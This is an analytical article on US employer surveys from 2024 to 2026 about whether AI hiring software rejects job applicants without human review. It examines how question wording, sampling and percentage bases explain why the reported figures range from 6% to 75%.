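# Surveys of employers on letting AI reject job applicants without human review

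## What it can mean for AI to reject an applicant without human review

An applicant tracking system is the software in which an employer receives, stores, sorts and answers job applications. Many can also reject applicants. Since 2024, survey publishers, mostly companies that sell resume templates and advice to job seekers, have asked American employers whether they let software do this with no person involved. The published results differ greatly, partly because several different practices more or less fit the description "AI rejects applicants without human review", and many employers could honestly answer either yes or no.

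### From the application form to the rejection email

An application usually starts as a form and a resume. The form often contains knockout questions, which are yes/no questions about eligibility where a wrong answer can end the application. The standard example is whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's careers advice also lists willingness to relocate and a degree in a particular field.

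*Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions*, a help page from the hiring-software vendor Kula, gives the example of a rule on years of experience. The employer sets the rule to reject any answer "lesser than" 5. If an applicant enters 3, the software marks them as rejected, attaches a reason, logs the name of the rule, and sends an email if the employer has set one up, all without anyone opening the application. This rule isn't AI in any interesting sense, since it only checks whether 3 is less than 5.

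Whether a yes/no filter counts as automatic rejection depends on the definition. Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, a set of interviews with recruiters by a resume-building company, defines it as the system moving someone to "rejected" without a person looking first, which includes these filters. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, does not regard the result as a "decision" because the filter only enforces a static rule and never evaluates the applicant, according to its *Key findings* on automated recruitment. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to opposite answers to a survey question about rejection by AI.

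Applicants who get past the knockout questions may then receive a match score, a number for how well the application fits the job. Older scores mostly count keywords. *Better Together* (2025), which reports two experiments with AI interviews, describes a conventional hiring process in which recruiters see a keyword-based score beside each application and use it without a fixed rule. They pass a shortlist to the hiring manager, who interviews. In newer products, the employer describes the ideal candidate in ordinary language and an AI model rates each resume against the description. The version in Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* marks every applicant as meeting, not meeting or "undecided" on each criterion and shows the percentage of criteria met. Some scores don't involve AI. The Access Group, for example, sells a system that gives points for answers on the application form and can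 reject anyone who scores too low.

An employer can use the scores to rank applicants, so that the recruiter starts with the highest, or can set a threshold below which the system rejects people by itself. The matching tool in Greenhouse, a large applicant tracking system, sorts people into categories from "Strong" to "Limited" and leaves every rejection to the hiring team. Kula lets employers set a threshold for automatic rejection. Kula's *Setting up AI screening criteria* uses a score of 28 as an example cut-off and recommends that employers check scores by hand for a while before they turn the feature on.

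Kula's *AI in application screening* describes a bug, since fixed, that could give applicants low marks for language skills their resumes clearly stated. The company generally describes its scoring as "decision support", but the same page states that a threshold is a form of automated action. An employer who has read only the marketing might therefore wrongly say that its AI never rejects anyone.

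In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of research on recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) complain that people lump different decisions together as one "AI match score", which makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell. Survey questions about "AI rejection" also lump different decisions together, which causes the same problem.

The rejection email is the last step, and its timing doesn't reliably show the applicant whether a person or software made the decision. The settings in Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* let an employer delay the email by a chosen number of business days after the software has rejected the applicant, so an email that arrives three days after the application may look like a person's decision. Recruiters who reject people by hand can schedule their emails too. Because applicants often can't tell how they were rejected, it makes sense to ask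 employers instead.

### One vacancy, 500 applicants, 40 read

Suppose that a vacancy draws 500 applicants and the recruiter reads 40 of them.

Five hundred applicants for one job is a lot, but not extraordinary. Fortune (2026) reported an average of about 254 applicants per job ad on Greenhouse, and HR Dive, using another vendor's data, reported an average of more than 300 per open role. For technical jobs in the Americas, Ashby's *EMEA Recruiter Productivity* gives 610 applications per hire. Reading 500 resumes is possible but tedious. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of resume screening at one firm, cites a median of 31 seconds per resume. At that pace, 500 resumes take about four hours and twenty minutes, and at a minute each they take more than eight hours.

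There are at least five ways for the recruiter to end up reading only 40.

In the first case, the employer sets knockout rules on work authorisation, location, a licence and years of experience, which together immediately reject 460 of the 500 applicants. The rules would have to be strict. One HR executive told Enhancv that her most effective question, about US residence and visa sponsorship, removes perhaps 30% of applicants, which would be 150 people here. A few such questions together could still reject 460.

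The employer can also set a threshold on the match score. If the AI model scores 500 resumes and 460 fall below the threshold, the system rejects those 460. This is probably what most people picture when they hear that AI rejected an applicant.

In a third version, the AI recommends and a person approves. The model marks 460 applicants as failing the criteria, and the recruiter filters the list to those applicants, selects them all and clicks "reject". A person has rejected all 460, but only by clicking a button. Kula's *Knockout questions* notes that a bulk rejection applies one reason, and one email if the employer sends any, to everyone selected. Vendors openly advertise the speed of this approach. The workflow in 100Hires' *Screen 50 Candidates in 5 Minutes with AI Scoring + Bulk Action* allows six seconds per applicant, although it includes a closer look at borderline cases before the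 final click. It is debatable whether approval at that speed counts as human review. The UK regulator sets a stricter test, which requires a person with the power to change the outcome to really consider each applicant.

The fourth version starts without a rejection step. The AI ranks the 500 applicants, and the recruiter reads down from the top and stops at number 40, having found enough good people. Weeks later, someone fills the job, the recruiter closes the vacancy, and the other 460 get a polite email or nothing. The AI didn't reject anyone, but its ranking determined which applicants were among the 460.

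In the final case, there is no AI, and the recruiter reads applications in the order they arrived and stops at 40. Ashby's *Application Review* lets recruiters start with the newest or the oldest application, and the HR executive with the visa question told Enhancv that she works "first-come, first-served" because she lacks the time to do anything else. Recruiters can also use other arbitrary orders. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) drew on work with a large European employer whose recruiters could sort candidates by last name, and sometimes searched only part of the pool. The paper examines what happens when a reader stops as soon as enough candidates have met a minimum standard. If two people both meet it and one place is left, the one higher on the list gets the place and the reader never evaluates the other, so a surname late in the alphabet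 can hurt an applicant as much as a low match score.

In all five cases, no person reads 460 of the 500 applications. How many of the five count as "AI rejects without human review" depends on how one takes the phrase:

| Arrangement | What picks out the 460 | Who rejects them | AI judges and software rejects | Software rejects, AI or not | Software settles who goes unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
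| Knockout rules | Answers on the form | Software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Match-score threshold | AI score | Software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bulk approval | AI assessment | Recruiter, in one click | No | No | Yes |
| Ranking | AI ranking | Recruiter, on closing the job | No | No | Yes |
| No AI | Order of arrival | Recruiter, on closing the job | No | No | No |

The strictest reading covers one arrangement, the middle reading two, and the broadest four. All three are plausible, and a hiring manager answering an online survey has to choose between them in a few seconds, usually without help from the people who wrote the question.

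The 460 applicants in the last row had the same outcome as the others, although no AI was involved. A high rejection rate does not indicate automation either. At the firm in *Hiring as Exploration*, human recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the resume stage, compared with 92% in the example here.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Every percentage has a base, the group it is a share of. If 600 of 1,000 companies use AI in hiring, and 300 of those let it reject applicants without human review, then 50% of the companies that use AI in hiring do this, but only 30% of all companies do. Reporting the 50% as "half of companies" would be wrong, because that figure leaves out the 400 companies that don't use AI in hiring.

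The share of companies that let AI reject applicants can also differ from the share of applicants whom AI rejects. Employers tend to turn these features on for one job at a time. In Kula, for example, knockout rules are set for each job and are off by default. The employers who spoke to the ICO used automated tools mainly for jobs with very many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles. Suppose a company has 100 vacancies with 500 applicants each, and it sets a score threshold on one vacancy that rejects 460 people. The company can truthfully say that it lets AI reject applicants, but AI rejected just under 1% of its 50,000 applicants. Conversely, if the few companies that automate rejection are the ones with enormous applicant pools, a small share of companies could account for a large share of rejections.

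### How much of the disagreement could be chance

Any survey that asks some employers rather than all of them will be off by a bit. For a random sample, the usual measure of that is the margin of error:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share who gave a certain answer, as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The square root is an estimate of how much the result would typically vary across repeated samples. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin on either side of the result, and the range this creates should contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. For 1,000 people and a result of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way.

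The margin of sampling error is largest for a result of 50 percent and shrinks as results approach 0 or 100 percent. Smaller groups have larger margins, which can mislead people when a report moves from the whole sample to a part of it. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives a margin of 6.9 percentage points for a subgroup of 200 within a survey of 1,000.

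The margin of error assumes random selection, meaning that everyone in the population had a known chance of being sampled. AAPOR says the margin does not apply to opt-in online surveys, whose respondents volunteered. Putting such a survey's numbers into the formula still produces something that looks like a margin of error, but it does not measure how far the volunteers differ from everyone else. Even with a random sample, the formula does not account for whether respondents understood the question.

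In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report*, 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with "limited human review". Two of Enhancv's 25 recruiters (8%) had automatic rejection other than through knockout questions. The share is much higher in a 2024 survey cited by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, in which 71% of business leaders said that their organisation lets AI reject candidates without human oversight. HR Tech Feed's *Survey*, a trade-press account of a later poll, reports that three in four companies do so.

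If the 6% and 75% figures had come from random samples of 1,000 people who all answered the same question, their margins of error would be about 1.5 and 2.7 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain a gap of nearly 70 points. The difference must come from who answered and what they thought they were being asked.

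## Resume Builder's finding that seven in ten companies let AI reject applicants

The 71% that SHRM cited comes from a survey commissioned by Resume Builder (2024), a company that provides resume templates and career advice to job seekers. The survey launched on 9 October 2024 on Pollfish, an online polling platform. It was completed by 948 people, whom the company described as "business leaders".

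That description is generous, because respondents did not have to work in HR or recruiting. They had to be over 25 and have a bachelor's degree, a household income of at least $75,000, and a job as a manager or above at a firm with more than 21 employees. They also had to say how much they knew about their company's hiring practices, but Resume Builder does not give the wording of that question or the level of knowledge it required. A finance manager who interviews a few candidates a year could qualify, and could know that the company uses AI in hiring without knowing what happens to an application with a low match score. The screening also relies on respondents describing themselves truthfully, which is a weakness of paid online polls.

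Of the managers surveyed, 21% said their companies let AI reject candidates at all stages of hiring without human review. Another 50% said their companies use AI for rejections only at the initial resume screening, and 29% said theirs keep human oversight of every rejection. Resume Builder combined the 21% and the 50% under the heading "7 in 10 Let AI Reject Candidates Without Human Oversight".

It isn't clear that the two numbers can be added. Resume Builder applies the words "without human review" only to the 21%. The 50% are companies that use AI to reject applicants at the resume stage, and Resume Builder doesn't say whether a person reviews those rejections. Perhaps the survey question included the phrase, which would make the addition valid. Otherwise, some of the 50% could be employers whose AI suggests rejections that a recruiter then approves.

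Resume Builder also treats "review" and "oversight" as the same thing. Suppose an employer lets software reject everyone below a threshold, and an HR manager checks a sample of the rejections once a month. The HR manager oversees the system but doesn't review most of the rejections. A respondent from that company could honestly choose either the answer about human oversight or the one about AI rejecting applicants at the resume stage.

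### Seven in ten of which companies

Only 51% of the companies in the poll used AI in hiring, and the rejection question almost certainly went only to them, or about 483 of the 948 respondents. Resume Builder does not state who was asked, but the three answers add up to 100%, and none of them is "we don't use AI". If everyone had been asked, the only sensible answer for the 49% whose companies don't use AI would have been that humans oversee every rejection, but only 29% of respondents chose it.

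To get the share of all companies, multiply the share that use AI by the share of those that let it reject:

any rejection by AI: 0.51 × 0.71 = 0.36

rejection by AI at every stage: 0.51 × 0.21 = 0.11

By Resume Builder's own numbers, a little over a third of companies let AI reject applicants, so the "seven in ten" figure is about twice as high as it should be. About one in nine companies let AI reject applicants throughout the hiring process.

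The same page also mislabels two percentages. Resume Builder reports that 51% of companies use AI in hiring, but shortly afterward it says that 82% of companies use AI to review resumes and that only 0.2% don't use it in hiring at all. The figures make sense if the 82% and the 0.2% are shares of the companies that use AI in hiring. In that case, about 42% of all companies use AI to review resumes, and the 0.2% is one of the 483 respondents at companies that use AI in hiring, presumably someone who picked "none of these" when asked what their company uses it for.

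Readers did get confused. Quinn (2024), in *1 in 4 Firms Now Using AI for Entire Hiring Process*, an article for the technology news site DIGIT, put the 0.2% directly above the 51% without comment. The "1 in 4" in the headline has an even smaller base. Of all the companies, 51% use AI in hiring, 23% of those use it for interviews, and 24% of those have it conduct the entire interview process. That is about 3% of all companies, and they have handed over the interviews, not the whole hiring process.

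Resume Builder's publicity made the figures easier to misread. Its press release of 31 October (Resume Builder, 2024) gave the 21% and the 50% as current practice. The sentence with the 50% also gave the share of companies that intended to keep human oversight in 2025, 35%, and the release left out the current share, 29%. The three published percentages add up to 106% because they are not one set of answers.

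The 36% is a share of the managers in this sample, speaking for their companies, rather than a share of companies. Pollfish surveyed people, and each person counted as one company. A firm with 2,000 managers is far more likely to appear in such a poll than a firm with three, and two respondents could work for the same employer and describe it differently. Since larger companies were more likely to use AI, according to Resume Builder, this probably pushes the numbers above a true count of companies, as does leaving out companies with 21 or fewer employees. The difference matters less to job applicants, because large employers also have more of the vacancies.

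### The 2025 repeat

Ten months later, a very similar poll led to the claim that three in four companies let AI reject applicants. Resume.org's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) reports answers from 1,399 full-time US workers, whom Pollfish surveyed in August 2025. Resume.org offers an online tool for building resumes. Another resume-template brand published the same results from the same 1,399 people as its own survey, so someone searching the web may mistake one poll for two that agree exactly.

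The respondents held management-level positions and had "extensive knowledge" of hiring at their companies. Resume.org's press release mentions no conditions on income, education or company size, so the sample may differ from the 2024 one in ways outsiders can't check.

This time 57% of companies used AI in hiring. Of those, 35% let it reject candidates at any stage, 39% let it do so only at the initial screening, and 26% required human oversight for every rejection. HR Dive reported the figures as shares of "the companies using AI". Resume.org left out that qualification in the sentence most people will quote, that three in four companies allow AI to reject candidates without human review. Among all companies, about 42% (0.57 × 0.74) allowed this, and about 20% (0.57 × 0.35) allowed it at any stage.

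The phrase "without human review" is also a problem because the longer write-up of the poll describes the 35% as companies that reject candidates "based on AI recommendations", and HR Dive used the same words. A company can do that with a person fully involved. The description fits both the recruiter in the earlier example who rejects 460 applicants in bulk and a recruiter who reads all 460 resumes and ends up agreeing with the software, and in both cases a person takes part in the rejection.

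In Resume.org's defence, the third answer was that the company requires human oversight for every rejection. A respondent who saw that option and didn't choose it was arguably admitting that some rejections get no oversight. That inference is reasonable if people compared all the options, but weaker if they stopped at the first one that sounded true. An answer about rejecting applicants on AI recommendations would immediately sound true to someone whose company uses such recommendations in any form.

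The headline of the press release, that one in three companies expects AI to run its entire hiring process by the end of 2026, shows that someone at Resume.org knew how to convert a figure to all companies. In the poll, 62% called this outcome extremely or very likely and another 15% fairly likely, which makes 77%. But those answers came from companies that planned to increase their use of AI over the next year, and these were 74% of a larger group. If the larger group is the AI users, then:

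0.57 × 0.74 × 0.77 = 0.32

That is about one in three. If the 74% were a share of all companies, the result would be 0.74 × 0.77 = 0.57, and the headline would have been "more than half". So the forecast seems to be a share of all companies, while the rejection figure in the same press release is a share of AI users. Expressed as a share of all companies, "3 in 4 companies" would have been "4 in 10".

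Journalists reported the forecast inconsistently. HR Dive wrote that a third of workers with knowledge of their company's hiring thought the outcome likely, while HRD's *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests* reports that 62% of such workers expected it. Either way, the forecast was probably far too high. In a 2026 Resume Genius poll, just 6% of hiring managers said that AI could even advance or reject candidates with limited human review, a much smaller role than running the entire hiring process.

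### Did employers change, or did the question?

The table compares what the 2024 respondents said their companies planned for 2025 with the later result. The first figure in each cell is the share of companies that use AI in hiring, or expected to, and the figure in brackets is the share of all companies. The bracketed figures for the plans are based on the assumption that the question went only to the 68% of companies that expected to be using AI by the end of 2025.

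| | October 2024 | Plans for 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rejects at all stages (2024) or any stage (2025) | 21% (11%) | 16% (11%) | 35% (20%) |
| AI rejects at the initial stage only | 50% (26%) | 49% (33%) | 39% (22%) |
| Total that let AI reject | 71% (36%) | 65% (44%) | 74% (42%) |
| Human oversight of every rejection | 29% (15%) | 35% (24%) | 26% (15%) |
| No AI in hiring | (49%) | (32%) | (43%) |

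Companies using AI planned, overall, to involve humans more. Under their plans, the share letting AI reject applicants at every stage would fall from 21% to 16%, and the share with human oversight of every rejection would rise from 29% to 35%. In the next poll, the first share had instead risen to 35%, more than twice the planned figure, and the second had fallen to 26%.

Employers may have changed their minds in the ten months between the polls. The tools improved, and plans to be more careful are easy to drop when applications pile up. But both polls used opt-in samples, with different entry conditions, so the rise from 21% to 35% needn't reflect any change among employers. If the samples had been random, that rise would be far too big for chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, though the rise in the total, from 71% to 74%, could easily be chance.

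A change in wording is the more likely explanation for at least a good part of the rise. The top answer was about rejection at *all* stages in 2024 and at *any* stage in 2025. "At any stage" can mean "at every stage", but it can also mean "at one or more stages", which is true of a company that rejects people only at resume screening. Such a company belongs with the 39% in the middle answer, but its manager could easily have picked the top answer, which got 35%. If many managers did this, the top answer would grow, the middle answer would shrink, and the total would stay about the same, as it did in the survey.

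The interview figures also suggest that "any stage" meant something looser than "every stage". In the 2025 poll, 34% of the companies using AI had it involved in interviews, and only half of those let it conduct them. If 35% of AI users let AI reject people at every stage, including interviews, then practically every company with AI in its interviews would have to let it reject interviewees with no person involved. Yet HR Dive reports that 71% of companies where AI conducts the interviews retain human oversight.

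Other questions in the two polls suggest that the wording of a category can affect the results considerably. When the wording stayed nearly the same, the results mostly did too. The share of AI users who had it review resumes went from 82% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, and the share who had it review assessments went from 64% to 66%. But 42% used AI to scan social media or personal websites in 2024, compared with 63% in 2025, when the category was "researching applicants". However, the share using AI for onboarding rose from 28% to 39% with no obvious change in wording, so changes in practice or in the make-up of the sample can also shift a result by 11 points.

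The plans also look more accurate when converted to a share of all companies. The 2024 respondents' plans imply that 44% of companies would let AI reject applicants in 2025, and the later poll found 42%. The close match is partly luck, because fewer companies adopted AI than expected, but a larger share of adopters let it reject people. Still, the plans predicted the total much better than the split between stages, so the total is the safer number to use.

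### What a yes could have meant

In 2024, 82% of companies using AI had it review resumes. If the 71% that let AI reject applicants without human review all did so based on resumes, they would make up 87% of the companies that had AI review resumes (71 out of 82). The same calculation for 2025 gives 94% (74 out of 79). The true proportions could be somewhat lower, because some companies might have AI reject people based on an assessment instead. Even so, the polls imply that very few companies use AI to review resumes and then have a person make the decision.

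The seven-in-ten figure is hard to believe, given that Greenhouse's matching tool rejects nobody by itself and Kula's knockout rules are off by default. Mike Bradshaw, vice president of talent at the HR software company Pinpoint, told SHRM that many recruiters automate rejection emails triggered by basic criteria such as location or experience, but that AI making nuanced hiring decisions on its own remains the exception. Bradshaw works for a vendor, which has reasons to play down how much its software decides. But his account suggests how so many managers could have answered yes in good faith. If a knockout question about the right to work counts as AI, a large majority of companies with modern hiring software may well let "AI" reject people. The finding would then be true in a sense, but it would have little to do with AI judging resumes.

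An earlier poll by the same company shows how different the answers can be when respondents get a clear alternative. For Resume Builder's *4 in 10 Companies Will Be Using AI Interviews by 2024* (2023), SurveyMonkey polled 1,013 people involved in hiring at their workplaces in June 2023. The poll found that 43% worked at companies that used AI interviews or planned to by 2024. Among these, 15% said the AI would make decisions on candidates without any human input, and 85% said it would give recommendations and a human would make the final decisions. The 15% amounts to about 6% of everyone who completed the survey.

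Sixteen months later, only 29% of AI users chose human oversight. Some of the gap must be real. The 2023 question was about interviews, and an employer might let software reject a resume but not a person who has been interviewed. Most of the 2023 answers were also about plans, since only 10% of respondents said their company already used AI interviews, and people tend to be optimistic about how careful they will be. But the arrangement in which AI recommends and a person decides is surely very common, and while respondents could choose it explicitly in 2023, the published 2024 results show no separate answer for it. A manager whose company works that way had to decide whether a recruiter's click counts as "human oversight". If it didn't seem to, the nearest answer was that AI rejects people at the resume stage.

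The polls still have strengths. Companies that say they use AI in hiring could mean anything from drafting job ads to rejecting thousands of people. Resume Builder asked about rejection directly, and separated companies that automate it throughout from those that do so only at the start. It also published its criteria for choosing respondents in enough detail for others to criticise them. The answers fit with another result from 2024, in which 48% of companies that planned to use AI in hiring said they were concerned about a lack of human oversight, an unusual concern if recruiters were carefully reading every application.

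A substantial minority of these managers' companies probably had software rejecting some applicants in 2024 without human review. The share in the sample is probably no higher than 36%, because the likely misreadings of the question mostly inflate the figure. Some managers may have counted knockout rules as AI, or included rejections that a recruiter had approved. Others may have missed automatic rejections, for instance because they didn't know a colleague had switched on a threshold, but that seems less common than misunderstanding the question.

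Neither company appears to have published its questionnaire or repeated the rejection question in 2026. A later Resume.org poll, covered in *1 in 5 Firms Halt Entry-Level Hiring Due to AI* (2025), asked about entry-level jobs and layoffs instead. The missing questionnaire matters most for the 50% of AI users in 2024 who limited AI rejection to resume screening. If their answer included the words "without human review", then managers at 71% of AI users reported rejection without human review. If it didn't, only the other 21%, who represent 11% of all companies, clearly reported it.

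## Two polls of early 2026 that disagree: MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius

In the first half of 2026, two other companies that sell resume-building tools published polls about AI in hiring. In MyPerfectResume's poll, 65% of respondents said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them, while in Resume Genius' poll, 6% said that AI can advance or reject applicants with limited human review. Each company surveyed 1,000 people in the United States through Pollfish, the platform also used for the 2024 and 2025 polls. Neither report includes the questionnaire, so readers have to infer the questions from the published answers.

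### What respondents told each company

MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 73% of respondents said their employers use AI in hiring decisions. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (2026) puts the share whose employers don't at 27%. Respondents also estimated the share of applicants the AI rejects: 26% said 1–25%, 25% said 26–50%, 11% said 51–75%, 3% said more than 75%, and 5% said none.

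The four bands add up to exactly 65%, so the headline figure is probably the sum of answers to a question about how much AI rejects. MyPerfectResume may never have asked whether AI rejects anyone.

Even at face value, the bands describe less rejection than the headline suggests. The average share of applicants whom AI rejects must lie between these two figures:

lower ends of the bands: 0.26 × 1% + 0.25 × 26% + 0.11 × 51% + 0.03 × 76% = 15%

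upper ends of the bands: 0.26 × 25% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.11 × 75% + 0.03 × 100% = 30%

This average counts every company equally, however many applicants it has. Even the upper figure is only about as high as the share of applicants that the HR executive's visa question removes by itself.

Resume Genius asked hiring managers what role AI plays in their decisions. Of all respondents, 32% said AI recommends or ranks candidates but humans make all final hiring decisions, 22% said it provides only administrative support, 19% said it screens out some candidates using rules set by humans, and 6% chose the answer about limited human review. These add up to 79%, the same share who said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring. So each respondent seems to have picked one answer, and the percentages include the 21% whose companies don't use AI.

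### Putting the answers on the same footing

Comparing 65% with 6% exaggerates the disagreement. Software that screens people out by human-set rules also rejects them, and a match-score threshold is one such rule. Resume Genius's list of main findings describes the 19% as using AI to "purposefully screen out applications before they get a human review". *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) also quotes the company's career expert, Eva Chan, who says job seekers' biggest mistake is assuming that a person reads their resume first. If the 19% belong with the 6%, then 25% of respondents reported some automatic rejection by AI.

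The two polls also define AI use differently, which the table allows for. A company that uses AI only to schedule interviews counts as a user in the Resume Genius poll, but its manager would probably have told MyPerfectResume that the company doesn't use AI in hiring decisions.

| Share of all respondents | MyPerfectResume | Resume Genius |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or AI only for administration | 27% | 43% (21% + 22%) |
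| AI helps to judge applicants but rejects nobody | 5% | 32% |
| AI rejects some applicants | 65% | 25% (19% + 6%) |
| Unaccounted for | 3% | 0% |

The remaining gap of 40 points is too large to be due to chance. With random samples, the margin of error on that difference would be only about 4 points.

The gap is also not explained by much by the larger share of MyPerfectResume's respondents who had AI judging applicants. Among those who did, 89% reported automatic rejection (65 out of 73), compared with 44% in the Resume Genius poll (25 out of 57). Applying the 44% to MyPerfectResume's larger group gives 32%, so the difference in group size accounts for only 7 of the 40 points between the polls. The polls disagree mainly about what employers do with AI once it is evaluating applicants.

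### Timing and age

Employers had more time to change their practices between the Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume polls than the publication dates suggest. Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems* (2026) covered the Resume Genius results in February, a month before MyPerfectResume ran its poll. But Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), which covers a follow-up poll from June, dates the earlier survey to 2025. The share of respondents using AI to screen resumes rose from 35% to 58% between the two Resume Genius polls.

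If automatic rejection grew in proportion to resume screening, the 25% would have become:

25% × 58/35 = 41%

This allowance for time is generous, since the June poll came three months after MyPerfectResume's. Resume Genius warns that some of the wording and answer options had changed. The June poll also accepted anyone on a company's hiring team, whereas the earlier respondents had to be directly responsible for hiring (Resume Genius, 2026). Even so, 24 points of the gap remain. It is also odd that only 58% of the June respondents had AI screening resumes at all, when three months earlier 65% of MyPerfectResume's respondents had reported AI rejecting applicants.

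Age is easier to rule out as the reason the polls disagree. In the earlier Resume Genius poll, 71% of managers worked at companies with an applicant tracking system, and the share ranged from 85% in Generation Z to 35% among baby boomers. MyPerfectResume published its respondents' ages in bands that roughly match the generations. Adjusting the Resume Genius poll to that age mix lowers its overall figure to about 67%. MyPerfectResume's respondents were therefore probably a little older, which should have lowered their reported use of hiring software.

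### Whether respondents thought of knockout rules as AI

As in the 2024 and 2025 polls, some managers may have counted knockout rules as AI. Journalists also confuse the two. For example, Wells (2026), in *5 Ways To Get Your Resume Past ATS, Hiring Managers Reveal*, calls an applicant tracking system "AI-powered software" and then cites Resume Genius' figures on screening by preset criteria.

Those figures come from a separate question in the Resume Genius poll. Asked about applicant tracking systems, 37% of managers said they let the system screen out applications using criteria they set, and 49% said they personally review resumes and use the system to flag, rank or organise them. Resume Genius does not say which managers these percentages are based on. If respondents could choose only one answer, the percentages must cover only managers with such a system, since 37% and 49% add up to more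 than the 71% who have one. The share of all managers whose system screens people out would then be 26% (0.71 × 0.37).

That is almost the same as the 25% who reported rejection by AI, and many managers may have described the same rules twice. If the two groups didn't overlap at all, which is very unlikely, the total would be 51%. So the treatment of knockout rules could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

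Question order might have led people to draw the line differently in the two polls. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* notes that people who have just answered a specific question often leave that subject out when they answer a more general one, to avoid repeating themselves. The Resume Genius report covers applicant tracking systems before AI. If the questionnaire followed the same order, some managers may have felt they had already covered knockout rules when they reached the AI questions. MyPerfectResume's report has no separate results on applicant tracking systems, so its respondents may have had only one place to mention such rules.

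### A question that presumes rejection

Asking how many applicants AI rejects suggests that it rejects some. MyPerfectResume's published results show four answers that count as yes and one that counts as no. An unsure respondent might well choose 1–25% as a modest guess, which would count towards the 65%. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* discusses a similar problem with yes/no and agree/disagree questions. Some people may agree by default when they are unsure or have never considered the matter, which can make a belief look more common than it is.

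Many respondents to the MyPerfectResume poll should have been unsure, because the answer depended on what proportion of applications the software had rejected unread, and few employers are likely to have calculated that. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 10–11% of respondents to the US Census Bureau's business survey didn't know whether their company used AI, which is a much easier question. Yet the published MyPerfectResume answers show that at most about 3% of respondents could have said they didn't know. Either MyPerfectResume didn't offer that option or people preferred to guess.

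Another result from the same poll suggests that some respondents did accept a false premise. When MyPerfectResume asked about AI in layoffs, 51% were confident that it is used fairly, 23% expressed doubts, and 26% said they don't use AI in layoff decisions. Taken literally, this means that 74% of employers use AI in layoffs. But only 52% said they use it for workforce planning, a category that includes restructuring. So at least 22% of respondents gave a view on AI in layoffs even though their companies apparently didn't use AI for such planning. They may have been judging employers in general, or they may not have counted layoffs as workforce planning. Either way, the 74% is not a credible measure of how many companies use AI in layoffs, and the 65% may have the same problem.

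Guessing by respondents in the lowest band can't explain the whole difference between the polls. Even if all 26% of respondents in that band were wrong, 39% would still have reported that AI rejects more than a quarter of applicants. That is well above Resume Genius' 25%, though close to the 41% that allows for growth.

### Milder answers and what they can hide

The Resume Genius question probably errs in the other direction, by undercounting automatic rejection. Its most popular answer was that AI recommends or ranks candidates but humans make all final hiring decisions, which is also true of many companies that reject people automatically. A manager whose software rejects 460 of 500 applicants might reasonably choose it, because a person still decides which of the other 40 to hire. Pew Research Center advises survey writers to avoid overlapping answers for reasons like this.

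People are also more likely to give an answer when a survey offers it. When Pew asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy when it was on a list of five issues, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. Resume Genius' list included a reassuring description of AI as an assistant, and MyPerfectResume's published answers contain nothing similar. Some managers may also have preferred to say they were in charge. Allen suggests that senior leaders now face the opposite pressure, to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, so the overall effect of wanting to look good is hard to predict.

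Even if all 32% who chose the reassuring answer worked at companies with automatic rejection, the Resume Genius total would be 57%, 8 points below MyPerfectResume's figure. That assumption is extreme, since at many companies a person does make every rejection.

The 6% is difficult to interpret because it covers AI that can advance candidates as well as AI that can reject them. It also includes companies with "limited" review, so the share with no review at all could be lower. In the same poll, 13% of managers said that AI can automatically send messages or move candidates forward by predefined criteria. Some of these companies may automate only the messages, and others probably chose the answer about human-set rules. Still, the 13% is a reason not to treat 6% as the share of companies where AI acts by itself.

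The question format may have lowered other Resume Genius figures. While 57% of managers chose answers in which AI recommends, ranks, screens out or decides, only 35% selected resume screening or ranking from a list of uses. Part of the difference could come from managers who use AI to score skills tests or find candidates online. Part could come from the list format, since people tend to skip items when they can tick as many as they like. Pew Research Center (2019) randomly gave half of 4,581 US adults such a list and asked the other half a yes-or-no question about each item. People were more likely to select an item when asked about it separately, and Pew now generally avoids the lists because it considers separate questions more accurate.

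Wording can have a large effect even in a survey with a far better sample than these two polls. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and asked about "any of its business functions" instead. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that measured AI use rose from about 10% to 17% with the change. The two resume companies' questions differ from each other much more than the Census Bureau's old and new wordings do.

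### HR employees or hiring managers

MyPerfectResume calls its respondents "hiring managers" in its findings and "human resources employees" in its methodology. The difference matters because HR staff are more likely to run the applicant tracking system and know its settings. A hiring manager may see only a shortlist and not know that software rejected anyone. If MyPerfectResume surveyed HR staff, its respondents may have known about automatic rejections that Resume Genius' hiring managers missed, and its higher figure would deserve more weight.

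However, most of the recruiters in Enhancv's sample also run such software, and automatic rejection beyond knockout questions was rare among them. MyPerfectResume's 89% implies that automatic rejection by AI is nearly universal among employers that use AI in hiring decisions. Enhancv's sample doesn't support that, though it is tiny.

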